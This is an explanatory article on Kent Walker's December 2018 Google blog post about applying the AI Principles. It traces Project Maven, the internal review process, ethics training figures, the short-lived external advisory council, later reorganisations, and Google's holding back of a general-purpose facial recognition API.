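# Kent Walker's "Google AI Principles updates, six months in" (December 2018)

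## What the post reported and why Google published it

*Google AI Principles updates, six months in* is a blog post of about 600 words by Kent Walker, then Google's senior vice president of global affairs. Google published it on its company blog, the Keyword, on 18 December 2018. Walker described how Google was applying its AI Principles, which Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had released that June. The principles list seven objectives for AI and four kinds of application Google would not pursue. Walker reported that staff had begun ethics training and that a new three-level internal review had completed more than 100 assessments of projects, products and deals. Google had also decided to hold off on offering a general-purpose facial recognition API, a service that would let any customer match faces to identities.

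Google developed its AI Principles during a staff revolt over a military contract. They kept their original form until February 2025, when Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) recounts this change in its report on a new and broader Pentagon deal.

### Project Maven

Bob Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven on 26 April 2017 with a two-page memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The Pentagon had more drone video than its analysts could watch, so Work wanted software that would detect and classify objects in the footage and raise alerts, first for the campaign against the Islamic State. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the team, said in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven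 to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* that the software would start with 38 classes of object. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon" and that the Pentagon could not build such a system without commercial partners.

Google became one of them in September 2017, under an 18-month contract held through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. Google told employees that its share was worth less than $10 million of Maven's initial $70 million budget, according to *Google to scrub US military deal protested by employees*, a Reuters story in Arab News. But The Intercept (2018) reported that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

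Accounts of what Google supplied differ. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, described "low-res object identification" in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018). Google maintained that it was providing only open-source software, and a spokesperson told Gizmodo (2018) that the technology flagged images for people to review. Staff who objected called the technology a "customized AI surveillance engine" that would find vehicles, track them and pass the results to the military. According to VentureBeat, Google also planned a "Google-earth-like" system in which analysts could click on a building, a vehicle or a crowd and see everything associated with it. These accounts are partly compatible, because engineers can build a custom tool on an open-source library, but a free library alone is unlikely to explain hopes of $250 million a year.

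Many employees first heard of the contract in late February 2018, and the press reported it in March. Staff then wrote a letter to Pichai, which South Asia Citizens Wire (2018) reprinted. They demanded that Google cancel Maven and "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Greene had assured them that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that once Google delivered the software, the military could easily use it to help with both. The letter had about 3,100 signatures when The New York Times covered it in April, nearly 4,000 by mid-May and more than 4,000 by the start of June.

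About a dozen people resigned. Reporting from the time does not support the higher figure, in the dozens, given in some later articles. Of the several who spoke to Gizmodo, some objected to the use of AI in drone warfare, while others had lost faith in how executives handled dissent. On 1 June Greene told cloud staff that the contract would lapse in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google would keep working on the project until the contract lapsed.

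The protest was probably only part of the reason Google wrote the AI Principles, though it at least gave Google a deadline and a public to answer to. Greene wrote in June that Google had seen the need for principles when it first considered the Maven contract. A Google spokesperson was already telling reporters about draft "policies and safeguards" when news of Maven broke, weeks before the staff letter became public. Yet Google signed the contract without principles in place. Greene reportedly apologized for this at a staff meeting in April and promised that Google would take on no more work of the kind until it had them (Fortune 2018, citing the trade publication Defense One).

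### The AI Principles of June 2018

Pichai published the Principles on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene's announcement. In *AI at Google: our principles*, he called them "concrete standards" that would govern research, products and business decisions. Under the seven objectives, AI should benefit society, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, incorporate privacy by design, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that accord with the Principles.

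Under the seventh objective Pichai listed four factors for judging likely uses:

- the primary purpose and likely use of the technology, including how close it is to a harmful use or how adaptable to one;
- whether it is unique or already generally available;
- whether its use will have a significant impact, which Pichai called scale;
- the nature of Google's involvement: supplying general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer, or developing a custom solution.

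The fourth factor soon mattered for Maven. The Intercept (2019) reported that Walker emailed staff early in 2019 to say that another company would take over the work and would use Google Cloud's basic computing service for some of it. Google considered the handover consistent with the Principles. Under the fourth factor, renting out servers counts differently from building an object detector, even if both serve the same mission.

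Pichai then set out four kinds of AI application that Google would neither design nor deploy:

1. Technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm". If Google saw "a material risk of harm", it would go ahead only if it believed "that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks", and then with "appropriate safety constraints".
2. Weapons or other technologies with the "principal purpose or implementation" of causing injury to people or "directly" facilitating it.
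3. Technologies that collect or use information for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms".
4. Technologies with a purpose that "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The first of these is a balancing test, although it appears in a list of prohibitions. It nearly repeats the first objective, under which Google would proceed where it believed the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks, and in both places Google does the weighing. The weapons exclusion has no such test, so a product that counts as a weapon is ruled out whatever its benefits. The exclusion's reach therefore depends on what counts as a weapon, and the phrase "principal purpose" leaves out a good deal. The principal purpose of software that sorts drone footage is image analysis, even if an analyst's findings lead to an air strike. Reviewers could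 reasonably disagree about whether such software "directly" facilitates injury. Greene wrote on the day of publication that Google would complete its Maven obligations in a way consistent with the Principles, which suggests that her division did not think the exclusion plainly ruled the work out.

Critics immediately objected that the Principles were vague. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Pichai had not specified which weapons or whose surveillance norms he meant. ARTICLE 19, a human rights group, welcomed the Principles as a starting point but objected to their vague language and weak provisions for transparency and accountability.

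Pichai was clearer about the work Google would continue to do with governments and the military: cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. He said Google would look for more work of this sort. The signatories of the staff letter had asked for a ban on all warfare technology and got a narrower rule. They had also asked Google to enforce its policy, and in June outsiders could not tell whether it was doing so. Walker's December post described what Google had done "to ensure we live up to the Principles in practice". Doubt about enforcement is the most likely reason for the post, though Walker never said so.

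### What Walker reported and what he left out

Walker recalled the Principles and a companion set of technical recommendations, then described staff training and the review structure: a Responsible Innovation team for first assessments, a group of senior experts, and a council of senior executives for the hardest cases. He wrote that Google had kept the Principles "intentionally high-level" so that they could adapt as technology and circumstances changed. Reviewers therefore had to decide how a principle applied and which should take priority when two conflicted.

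Walker wrote that Google had assessed the scale, severity and likelihood of best- and worst-case outcomes for each product and deal. Most cases "aligned with the Principles", such as the addition of guidelines on inclusive machine learning to Cloud AutoML, a Google Cloud product line. Google had modified some other efforts, such as research on visual speech recognition (lip-reading by computer), to spell out the assistive benefits and the model's limits. It had held off in "a small number" of cases, such as the facial recognition API. Walker ended with a plan for an external advisory group.

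Walker's post mentioned neither Maven nor the military, even though the Maven contract still had three months to run and Greene had promised to make it consistent with the Principles. The internal review did consider Maven at some point, since Walker told staff in an early 2019 email that it had approved the project's new vendor. The public learned of the approval because The Intercept obtained the email.

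Walker also named no reviewer, an omission that 9to5Google noted at the time, and he listed no deal that Google had refused. He gave no figures for "most", "some" and "a small number". The reviews also covered deals, but all his examples are products or research, so a reader could not tell whether Google had turned away any customers. Giving a count would hardly have conflicted with the ordinary reasons a company has for not naming clients it has rejected.

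Walker also did not say which projects had bypassed the review. A Google spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider that Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, was not among the 100. Readers therefore cannot compare the number of projects Google sent to its reviewers with the number it could have sent.

### Staff training

Walker was most specific about training, so this part of the post is the easiest to check against later figures. Google's main effort was a course adapted from "Ethics in Technology Practice", a project of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, with added material on the AI Principles. More than 100 employees from different countries had tried out the course, and Walker planned to open it to everyone "in the future". The Spanish version of the post gives a slightly more specific timeframe, "in the coming quarters" (Google, 2018).

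The course was only weeks old when the post appeared. According to Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), it launched in the last quarter of 2018 and included case studies, a review of the Principles and information on whom to ask questions within Google. A separate version for leaders covered incentives, performance metrics and team dynamics. Google also gave that version to senior members of the body that advises on difficult reviews.

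Walker also listed a speaker series but gave no audience figures. Its eight sessions had 11 outside speakers, on subjects from bias in language processing to AI in criminal justice.

The largest figure in Walker's post is the more than 21,000 employees who had trained with Google's free online Machine Learning Crash Course. Google had recently added a fairness module, then available only in English, about how bias enters training data and how to reduce it. The figure covers the whole course, so it includes anyone who finished before the module was added, and it doesn't show how many of the others took the module. The 2019 progress update is a better guide to fairness training. In it, Google counted more than 10,000 employees who had taken training on unfair bias in machine learning, but did not say how many had used this module.

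Google published further counts in its July 2020 update and again in Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020). For courses on ethics and the Principles, they run as follows:

| Reported by | Training | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Google, December 2018 | Ethics course | more than 100 |
| Google, 2019 | Ethics course, in person | about 200, including more than 50 senior leaders |
| Google, July 2020 | Ethics course | more than 800 |
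| Google, July 2020 | Issue-spotting course, pilot | more than 2,000 |
| Google, July 2020 | Issue-spotting course, mandatory version for customer-facing Cloud teams | 5,000 |
| Google, later in 2020 | "AI Principles in Practice" | more than 10,000 |

The rows should not be added together. "AI Principles in Practice" is almost certainly the formal name of the issue-spotting course, since both had an in-person pilot of more than 2,000 people and taught staff to recognise and escalate problems. Its total may well include the Cloud employees.

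The ethics course itself grew slowly. In 2019 Google hoped that thousands of employees would take a self-service video version by the end of the year, but in July 2020 it reported that only about 800 people had taken the course. The large numbers came from the newer course, which Google offered online in an hour-long version and made compulsory for some of its sales-facing staff. Commenting on the July figures in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute praised the idea of a mandatory course but wrote that deployment rates "appear to be quite low".

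Attendance counts show that a programme exists and roughly how fast it is spreading. They are weaker evidence of its reach, because Google did not state how many people each course was meant for. The 5,000 Cloud employees could be nearly all of the customer-facing teams or a fraction of them. It also matters whether people chose to attend. The first 100 people to try an ethics course may have been those already inclined to worry about ethics, while a compulsory hour also reaches people who are indifferent to ethics but may not change what they do.

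The counts don't show whether training changed any decision. Google could have provided better evidence, since by 2020 any employee could request an AI Principles review. It could have reported how many requests came from people who had taken a course, whether requests from the Cloud teams rose after the mandatory version began, and how many of those requests led to a changed product or a declined deal. None of its updates from 2018 to 2020 gave those numbers.

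## How Google reviewed projects, and who checked the reviewers

An AI Principles review is Google's internal assessment of whether a project, product or deal fits the AI Principles. Google employees carry it out, and Google executives settle the hardest cases. In an independent audit, an outsider with no stake in the launch examines the evidence and reports to someone other than the managers who want to go ahead. Google's reviewers also cooperated more with project teams than an auditor would. In its 2020 report, Google said they worked with the teams "in an iterative fashion" to solve whatever problems came up. That is probably the best way to improve a product while it is still easy to change, but people who have helped to shape a product are poorly placed to judge it afterwards.

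### From request to decision

Reviews usually began with a request, which any employee could make about a product, research paper or partnership. The central team also searched the company's pipeline of research and customer deals for risky projects. Google said in 2020 that it reserved formal reviews for projects in sensitive fields or with ethical problems that had no clear-cut solution. Teams with smaller questions could go to office hours.

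The Responsible Innovation team made the first assessment. Jen Gennai, who had co-written the Principles, founded the team, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. The December post listed its members as user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, policy and privacy advisers and legal experts, some of them part-time. The team started with about half a dozen full-time employees, according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). Google did more than 100 reviews in six months, or about four a week, so the typical review in 2018 was probably quite short.

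The team worked out which principles applied, looked for similar cases and consulted specialists in fields such as privacy and security. A group of senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, supplied deeper technical knowledge. A council of senior executives above both groups handled the most difficult cases and any decision that affected several products. By 2021 Google called it the Advanced Technology Review Council and described it as a rotating committee of product, research and business executives. Executives with products to ship may be inclined to approve projects, though a council without them might have lacked the authority to stop a large one.

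Google had also rearranged the three levels by then. Specialists inside the product teams now formed the first, and the Responsible Innovation team shared the second with committees for particular parts of the business. Google Cloud had two of these committees, one for products in development and one for custom AI deals. Google reported that the four senior executives on the deal committee had to agree unanimously. Any one of them could therefore block either an approval or a refusal, and the case could then go to a higher level.

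### Judging harm and using precedents

Walker did not define the "scale, severity, and likelihood" by which reviewers judged best and worst cases. If the words have their ordinary meaning, reviewers would ask how many people an outcome would affect, how much it would harm or help them, and how probable it was. They had to assess benefits as well as harms this way, because the Principles allow a risky project if its benefits are large enough.

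Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* came closer to a formula, describing risk as a function of the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. If reviewers took that literally, they could rate an unlikely catastrophe the same as a common nuisance. Reviewers estimated the "inherent" risk, the risk before any safeguards. They also considered the harm of not launching, for instance when a medical tool could have helped specialists diagnose a disease. The formula helps to rank risks, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

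Past decisions gave reviewers some guidance on that. In a one-page summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*, Google compared its method to case law: reviewers apply precedents, and a new decision can become a precedent. The central team kept a library of case studies and revisited them as new solutions emerged. Outsiders cannot read this library, so they cannot check whether reviewers treated similar projects alike. Courts differ in that they generally publish their opinions, which lets a losing party argue that a judge has misread an earlier case.

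Credit scoring is the best public example of Google's reviews following precedent. In 2019 Cloud's product committee concluded that a creditworthiness product built with current technology and data could produce unequal outcomes by race and gender. The committee reaffirmed this in mid-2020. Over the same year the deal committee considered several custom credit projects and, Google reported, decided not to pursue many of them. Cloud then paused all custom work on creditworthiness until it could reduce the risks. Walker gave no example of a rejected deal in 2018, so this is much better evidence that the reviews could lead Google to turn down business.

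Reviewers also needed help with the four exclusions, but Google didn't pilot a framework for deciding when a project broke the one on surveillance until 2022. Reviewers were to consider the end use, then the user (such as a government, a company or an individual), then possible safeguards such as compulsory face blurring. Any acceptable use had to meet four minimum norms: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. Google said the framework had been pivotal in reviewing Dynamic World, which was a fairly easy case for a surveillance rule because it is a dataset that tracks land use from satellite images.

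### Approved, modified or held

Walker gave one example of each outcome. The approved case, the inclusive machine learning guidelines in Cloud AutoML, is an odd choice because it was itself an ethics measure. Few people would expect it to fail review, and it doesn't show how reviewers handled a product with serious arguments on both sides.

The modified case was the lip-reading research. A lip-reading system could help people who cannot speak aloud, but it could also let someone eavesdrop on a conversation filmed without sound. Google wrote that the changes were meant to "clearly outline" the benefits and limits, so the researchers probably changed how they described the system rather than the system itself. Walker did not name the research, but *Large-Scale Visual Speech Recognition* (2018), by Shillingford and colleagues, is a plausible candidate given its subject and date.

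The general-purpose facial recognition API was the case Google put on hold. Walker promised only to wait until Google had worked through "important technology and policy questions". A team could in principle come back with a narrower product or better safeguards.

### Text-to-speech

Google published enough about text-to-speech for readers to follow the technology through several reviews. The first review covered a research paper on a network that engineers could train once and then adapt to new speakers with much less data and time. Google wrote in its 2019 update, *Responsible AI*, that the technique could help people who had lost their voices to illness or surgery, but that someone could also use it to imitate a person's voice and deceive others.

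Reviewers cleared the paper mainly because the network needed better recordings than arbitrary clips from the internet, and because listeners could still tell the synthetic voice from the real one. Both reasons depended on the technology of 2019 and would weaken as models improved, so the approval should have lasted only a short time.

Google returned to the subject within about a year, when teams wanted to put text-to-speech into products. Several reviews went to the executive council because the decision would affect much of the company. The executives weighed easier-to-use products and better accessibility against the risks of impersonation, media manipulation and defamation. Google reported in July 2020 that they backed the technology for its own products, but only with user consent and on-device privacy and security measures. They refused to let teams open-source the models because others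 might use them to make deepfakes.

The two decisions are consistent because Google can set conditions on its own product and withdraw it if people abuse it, but it cannot recall a model that others have already downloaded. The condition about devices is harder to understand, because Google gave its Cloud Text-to-Speech service as an example of the policy in practice, and a cloud service runs mainly on Google's servers. The company did not explain how on-device measures would protect anyone in that case.

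Reviewers made a similar decision in another case from 2020. Researchers from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, had found five types of attack that could fool a leading deepfake detector, and the Google researcher asked for a review before publishing. The reviewers approved the paper because it could help others build more robust detectors, but Google did not release the model.

### What the review counts leave out

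Readers can't calculate a refusal rate from "more than 100 reviews", because Walker gave no numbers for the outcomes and counted reviews rather than projects. One project can go through many reviews. Google reported that LaMDA, a conversational language model, had been through 11 by late 2022. Suppose Google put five projects on hold in 2018. That would be 5% of projects if the 100 reviews covered 100 projects, but 10% if they covered 50. Text-to-speech is also hard to count as simply approved or refused, because reviewers approved one use and refused another.

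Later totals have the same problem. Google reported "hundreds" of reviews in 2020 and again in 2022. Its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reported over 500, more than double the previous year's count. Google's most informative remark on outcomes came in 2022, when it wrote that most reviews ended in approval if the team applied the reviewers' suggestions. A high approval rate could mean that the process is lax, or that it is strict and teams have learned not to propose things that will fail. To tell which, an outsider would need to see what the reviewers asked for and whether the teams did it.

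### From review team to launch approvals

Most of the reviews in 2023 concerned generative AI, which Google was racing to put into its products. Its executive council had decided in 2021 that research on large language models could continue cautiously, but that no such model should launch without a full review. By 2023 Google was reviewing every generative AI project. In April of that year, however, workers said the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2023), citing Bloomberg. The accounts can both be true, because a company can hold more reviews while giving each one less time or weight.

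In 2022 Google moved the Responsible Innovation team into the Office of Compliance and Integrity, and in 2023 it began folding AI reviews into its general system for managing business risk. A larger reorganisation followed early in 2024. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai told staff that responsible AI teams in Google's research division would join Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, and that "other responsibility teams" had recently moved to Trust and Safety. He argued that this would make accountability clearer and bring the teams closer to the people building models and products.

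Pichai did not name the Responsible Innovation team in that note. Laurie Richardson, the head of Trust and Safety, introduced Google's next annual report, *End-to-end responsibility* (2024). It divided responsible AI work into four phases: research, design, govern and share. Moving reviewers closer to product teams may let them step in earlier, but it may also make it harder for them to object, a risk Pichai did not address in his note.

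By February 2026 Google described a system of launch approvals. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of models, while applications go through central expert risk reviews and forums for particular kinds of product. An AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet board members advises on the long-term risks and opportunities of artificial general intelligence. A check before each launch should miss fewer products than a process that relied partly on employees to request reviews. But Google's description of these forums mentions only launches, whereas the 2018 reviews also covered customer deals.

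The standard that reviewers applied had also changed. Richardson and King (2026) presented *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* as an account of how Google applies its AI Principles, but by then the Principles no longer contained the four exclusions. Reviewers can therefore no longer tell a team that its project falls into a category Google has publicly ruled out, as they could in 2018. They have to make their case by weighing risks and benefits, which gives a determined product team more room to argue.

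Google reorganised again in August 2026, when it decided to move DeepMind's responsibility unit of roughly 90 people into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. Walker led global affairs when he wrote the December post. *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), from the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, relays a Wall Street Journal report of the move. The unit tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini teams were building.

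### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had raised the problem of secrecy on the day Google published the Principles. EFF thought the Principles were promising and recommended that other companies consider similar ones. But Google had not committed to independent and transparent review, so the public would have to rely on the company's "internal, secret processes". EFF accepted that this was normal in corporate governance but argued that the stakes in AI were high enough to justify more.

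Google answered part of this over the following years by publishing case studies, describing its committees and disclosing some refusals. EFF had also asked Google to measure surveillance against the Necessary and Proportionate Principles, a set of human rights standards, and the 2022 framework included necessity and proportionality among its minimum norms. Google also commissioned an outside human rights assessment of its celebrity recognition tool, and in 2020 it set up a quarterly roundtable with academics and leaders of non-profit groups. According to Google, outside evaluators including Apollo Research assessed Gemini 3, a model it released in 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute had early access to it.

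These measures gave Google outside advice and outside tests of particular products, but they did not let outsiders pick a review at random from the case library and check whether the decision was sound. Google also chose which cases to publish, and a company is unlikely to choose the ones it handled badly.

### The external advisory council

In December 2018 Walker promised an external advisory group to "complement" the internal process, which became the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC). Walker (2019) announced its eight members on 26 March in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the former diplomat William Burns and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google planned to hold four council meetings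 that year and publish a summary of the discussions.

The council's powers were modest. Google (2019) described its role as considering "complex challenges" and offering perspectives to inform the company's work, which is much less than auditing reviews. But *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019) says members expected to spend a whole day of their first meeting stress-testing a proposed policy on face recognition. They would have seen the policy while Google could still change it, which is more access than outsiders usually got.

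The meeting never took place. On 1 April, employees writing as Googlers against transphobia and hate published *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019). They argued that by choosing James, Google had put closeness to power ahead of the wellbeing of trans people, other LGBTQ people and immigrants. Almost a thousand people, including academics and others outside Google, had signed by the time MIT Technology Review published *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019) that day. A later copy credits the letter to 2,476 Google employees. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, had meanwhile withdrawn from the council.

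Google dissolved ATEAC on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. In a note added to Walker's original post, Google wrote that the council could not function as intended "in the current environment" and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions. The protest over who should sit on the council succeeded before anyone could find out how much influence the council would have. If ATEAC had survived, it would have met only part of EFF's objection, because Google chose its members and kept the final decision.

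In a shareholder proposal from the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024), some investors later asked Alphabet's board to make its audit and compliance committee responsible for overseeing the company's AI activities and ensuring that managers fully implemented the AI Principles. Directors could have demanded files that the public cannot see, though they are not outsiders in the sense EFF had in mind.

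### The auditors of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December. Each will also form an internal team for the same purpose, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. These are the first deadlines under the White House accord on AI that the companies signed in September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, pointed out that the commitments remain voluntary and that the companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish.

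These auditors probably won't examine AI Principles reviews as such, because the published commitments concern the safety of models, including controls to stop them from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies also aim to have independent board committees meet by 31 January 2027, but those committees will check compliance with the accord, not with Google's own Principles, which were the subject of the 2024 shareholder proposal. An auditor studying a Gemini model might well ask for the records of DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which would bring an outsider closer to Google's internal decisions than ATEAC came, but they would have little reason to ask why Google accepted or refused a customer's credit-scoring project.

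## The decision to hold off on facial recognition

Walker named only one product as being on hold, a general-purpose facial recognition API, and he did not explain the term. The decision was narrower than it may sound, because people use "facial recognition" to refer to several tasks with quite different risks.

### What Google declined to sell

Google has distinguished these tasks in *Our approach to facial recognition*, a 2019 policy page, and in its *Response to Request for Information*, a 2022 submission to the White House.

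- Face detection establishes that an image contains a face, and where. A camera can use it to sharpen blurred faces.
- Face clustering groups pictures of faces that look alike, without attaching a name to them.
- One-to-one verification, which Google calls authentication, compares a face with a single stored record to check that someone is who they claim to be. Some phones unlock this way.
- One-to-many identification compares a face with a whole database to find out whose it is.

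A one-to-many search is more likely to produce false matches than verification because it makes more comparisons. Suppose a system wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons. Verification takes one comparison, so a stranger would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of unlocking your phone. A search through a million faces takes a million comparisons and would produce ten false matches on average. The operator can require closer matches, but the system will then miss more of the people it should find.

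Mistakes in a search can also do more damage. Google told the White House that a false match can lead to someone being wrongly accused of a crime. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photos of members of Congress through Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, which wrongly matched 28 of them with police suspects. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong settings, according to the BBC's *Google executive warns of face ID bias*. Even if Amazon was right, customers of such a service can use the wrong settings too.

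An API lets outside developers send images from their own software and get results back. If it is general-purpose, the customer also chooses whose faces to search for and why. A school could use it to take attendance and a police force to identify people at a protest, and the requests might look much the same to Google. The company could cut off an abusive customer only after learning of the abuse. With a restricted product, Google can decide in advance whose faces are in the database, who may search it and with what footage.

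### A ban, a delay or an existing practice

Google was already declining to sell facial recognition years before it had AI Principles. "We actually built that technology and we withheld it," Eric Schmidt, then its executive chairman, told a conference in 2011, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*. When Google Cloud launched its Vision API, an image analysis service, it offered face detection but told developers that the service did not support facial recognition (Google Cloud, 2015). Greene told the BBC in July 2018 that Google had not opened its technology to the public because the data had "inherent biases" and the company needed to be careful.

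Walker announced the position on 13 December 2018, five days before the December post. He did so near the end of a post by Google about AI projects in Asia, most of which concerned matters such as screening for diabetic eye disease in Thailand. Google has since described the decision in several ways:

| Date | Google's wording | What it states |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | "We don't support facial recognition" | existing practice |
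| 13 December 2018 | Google Cloud "has chosen not to offer" the APIs "before working through important technology and policy questions" | existing practice, with a condition for ending it |
| 18 December 2018 | "decided to hold off on offering functionality" until it had worked through the questions | delay |
| July 2020 | decided "several years ago, not to make" the technology "commercially available" | past decision, no condition |
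| 2021, overview of annual report | "affirming not to release" the APIs "despite potential business opportunities" | past decision, no condition |
| 2021, body of the same report | executives "affirmed" a proposal not to offer the APIs "before working through" the questions | delay |
| January 2022 | "would not offer" the APIs "before working through key technology and policy questions" | delay |

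None of these statements is a permanent ban. The 2020 wording comes closest, but the condition returned in 2021 and 2022, so Google had probably shortened the statement without changing the policy. A promise to work through some questions before selling a product is also easy to keep, because Google did not name the questions or say who would judge the answers. It could start selling at any time without clearly breaking the promise.

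The decision also predates the review process that Walker credited with it. The phrase "several years ago", used in July 2020, fits the practice of 2015 much better than a review held in 2018. Google gave the clearest account in 2021, when it wrote that its executive council had affirmed a proposal from Google Cloud's product reviewers and advised them to concentrate on narrow uses. The executives therefore agreed with the business that would have sold the API. In 2022 Google also linked the decision to a human rights assessment by BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a non-profit consultancy. Google commissioned that assessment in 2018, so it cannot explain a refusal from 2015 either.

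The review did turn one division's practice into a decision by senior executives, which a product manager could not easily reverse. It also set a precedent, since Google's summary of the review process gives the company's approach to facial recognition as the example of a past decision that reviewers apply to new cases. But the case is weak evidence that the reviews stopped anything Google would otherwise have sold.

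### How rights groups and reporters read it

The ACLU (2018) called the announcement "a strong first step" on the day it appeared and promised to keep up the pressure. It summarised Google's position as a commitment not to sell a "facial recognition surveillance product" until "the technology's dangers are addressed". Walker had promised less, since a company can work through questions about a danger and then decide to accept it.

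Reporters described the decision more carefully. The technology site Pocket-lint pointed out that Google had not ruled out selling facial recognition in the future. According to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Bloomberg noted that Walker did not specify which questions Google had to work through first or say whether it would refuse police and military customers. Biometric Update's *Google Cloud pauses facial recognition offering to work out responsible use challenges* treated the decision as a pause, although Google had no such product on sale.

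Google's main competitors took different positions. Amazon was selling Rekognition to government agencies. Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, told staff in November 2018 that he felt "really great" about Rekognition's value to customers, including those in law enforcement, according to Silicon Republic's *Amazon addresses staff worries about facial recognition and law enforcement*. Microsoft (2018) called for laws to regulate facial recognition and adopted six principles, including fairness and transparency, for developing and deploying its own facial recognition technology.

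On 15 January 2019, a coalition of more than 85 groups wrote to Amazon, Microsoft and Google (Abril, 2019, *Coalition Pressures Amazon, Microsoft, and Google to Keep Facial Recognition Surveillance Away*). In the letter to Google, addressed to Pichai and Walker, the groups welcomed what the company had done so far and asked it to "fully commit" to never releasing a face recognition product that governments could use (ACLU, 2019).

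The coalition and Google disagreed about what would make facial recognition safe to sell. Walker's wording suggests that better technology and clearer policy might be enough. The coalition argued that only an end to government use would fully address the dangers, because governments would turn the technology on immigrants, religious minorities and people of colour. Better accuracy would not meet this objection and might strengthen it, since a more accurate system is also better at tracking protesters. Governments could use almost any openly sold recognition API, so Google could have met the coalition's demand only by selling none or by screening every customer.

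### Celebrity Recognition

Google Cloud did start selling a restricted recognition tool, Celebrity Recognition, ten months after the December post. It performs one-to-many identification, comparing faces in a customer's pictures or video with a gallery of thousands of celebrities and returning a name and the position of the face, according to Google Cloud's *Celebrity recognition*. A film studio could use it to find every scene in its archive with a particular actor.

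Developers use the tool through the Vision API's ordinary face detection feature by adding a setting that selects the celebrity gallery. The restrictions on the gallery and the customers therefore keep the tool from being general-purpose. Barnes and Schwartz (2019), in *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers*, explained that customers cannot add anyone to the gallery, even for private use. Each customer must also pass a manual review to show that it is an established media or entertainment company, or a partner of one, with an approved use for professionally produced content.

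BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019), conducted while Google was still developing the tool, identified several risks. Celebrity has no agreed definition, so a gallery might include children. Some performers may not have given informed consent to the use of their image, and fame can expose people to harassment on a large scale. BSR thought mainstream films might carry considerably less risk than news, user-generated video or closed-circuit television. It also warned that governments might press media companies to remove content featuring politically active celebrities.

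Google adopted four of BSR's recommendations before launch, according to Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee (2019), in *Google’s Human Rights by Design*:

- terms of service that limit the tool to professionally filmed content which the customer owns or has consent to use;
- a gallery limited to people whose main profession involves voluntarily attracting media attention;
- a way for celebrities to opt out;
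- an approval process for customers.

The definition at launch was even narrower. Barnes and Schwartz described the people in the gallery as actors or athletes who choose to appear on television or in films for a living, which would leave out most politicians.

Google paid for the assessment, though BSR kept editorial control. BSR said that such tools may identify some racial groups less accurately, but it did not review performance data and so could not say whether this one did. The opt-out helps only celebrities who know that the tool exists. BSR acknowledged that Google would have trouble checking whether customers kept to the terms, because Google can see little of how they use the API. The fixed gallery is probably the best protection, since a customer who broke the terms by running the tool on street cameras could still identify only celebrities.

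Celebrity Recognition is therefore consistent with what Walker wrote in 2018 and with the executives' advice to focus on narrow uses. BSR's effect is harder to judge. It worked with the product team from an early stage, so outsiders cannot tell which safeguards Google would have chosen anyway.

### Consumer products and customers who build their own

Walker's commitment covered an API for developers, so it did not affect the face features in Google's consumer products. Some of these carry little risk. Google's *Nest Hub Max* describes one, Face Match, which lets a home display recognise members of a household. Each person has to turn it on for themselves, and the matching takes place on the device. Nest security cameras are a harder case, because the owner decides whether the camera recognises familiar faces and a visitor may have no say.

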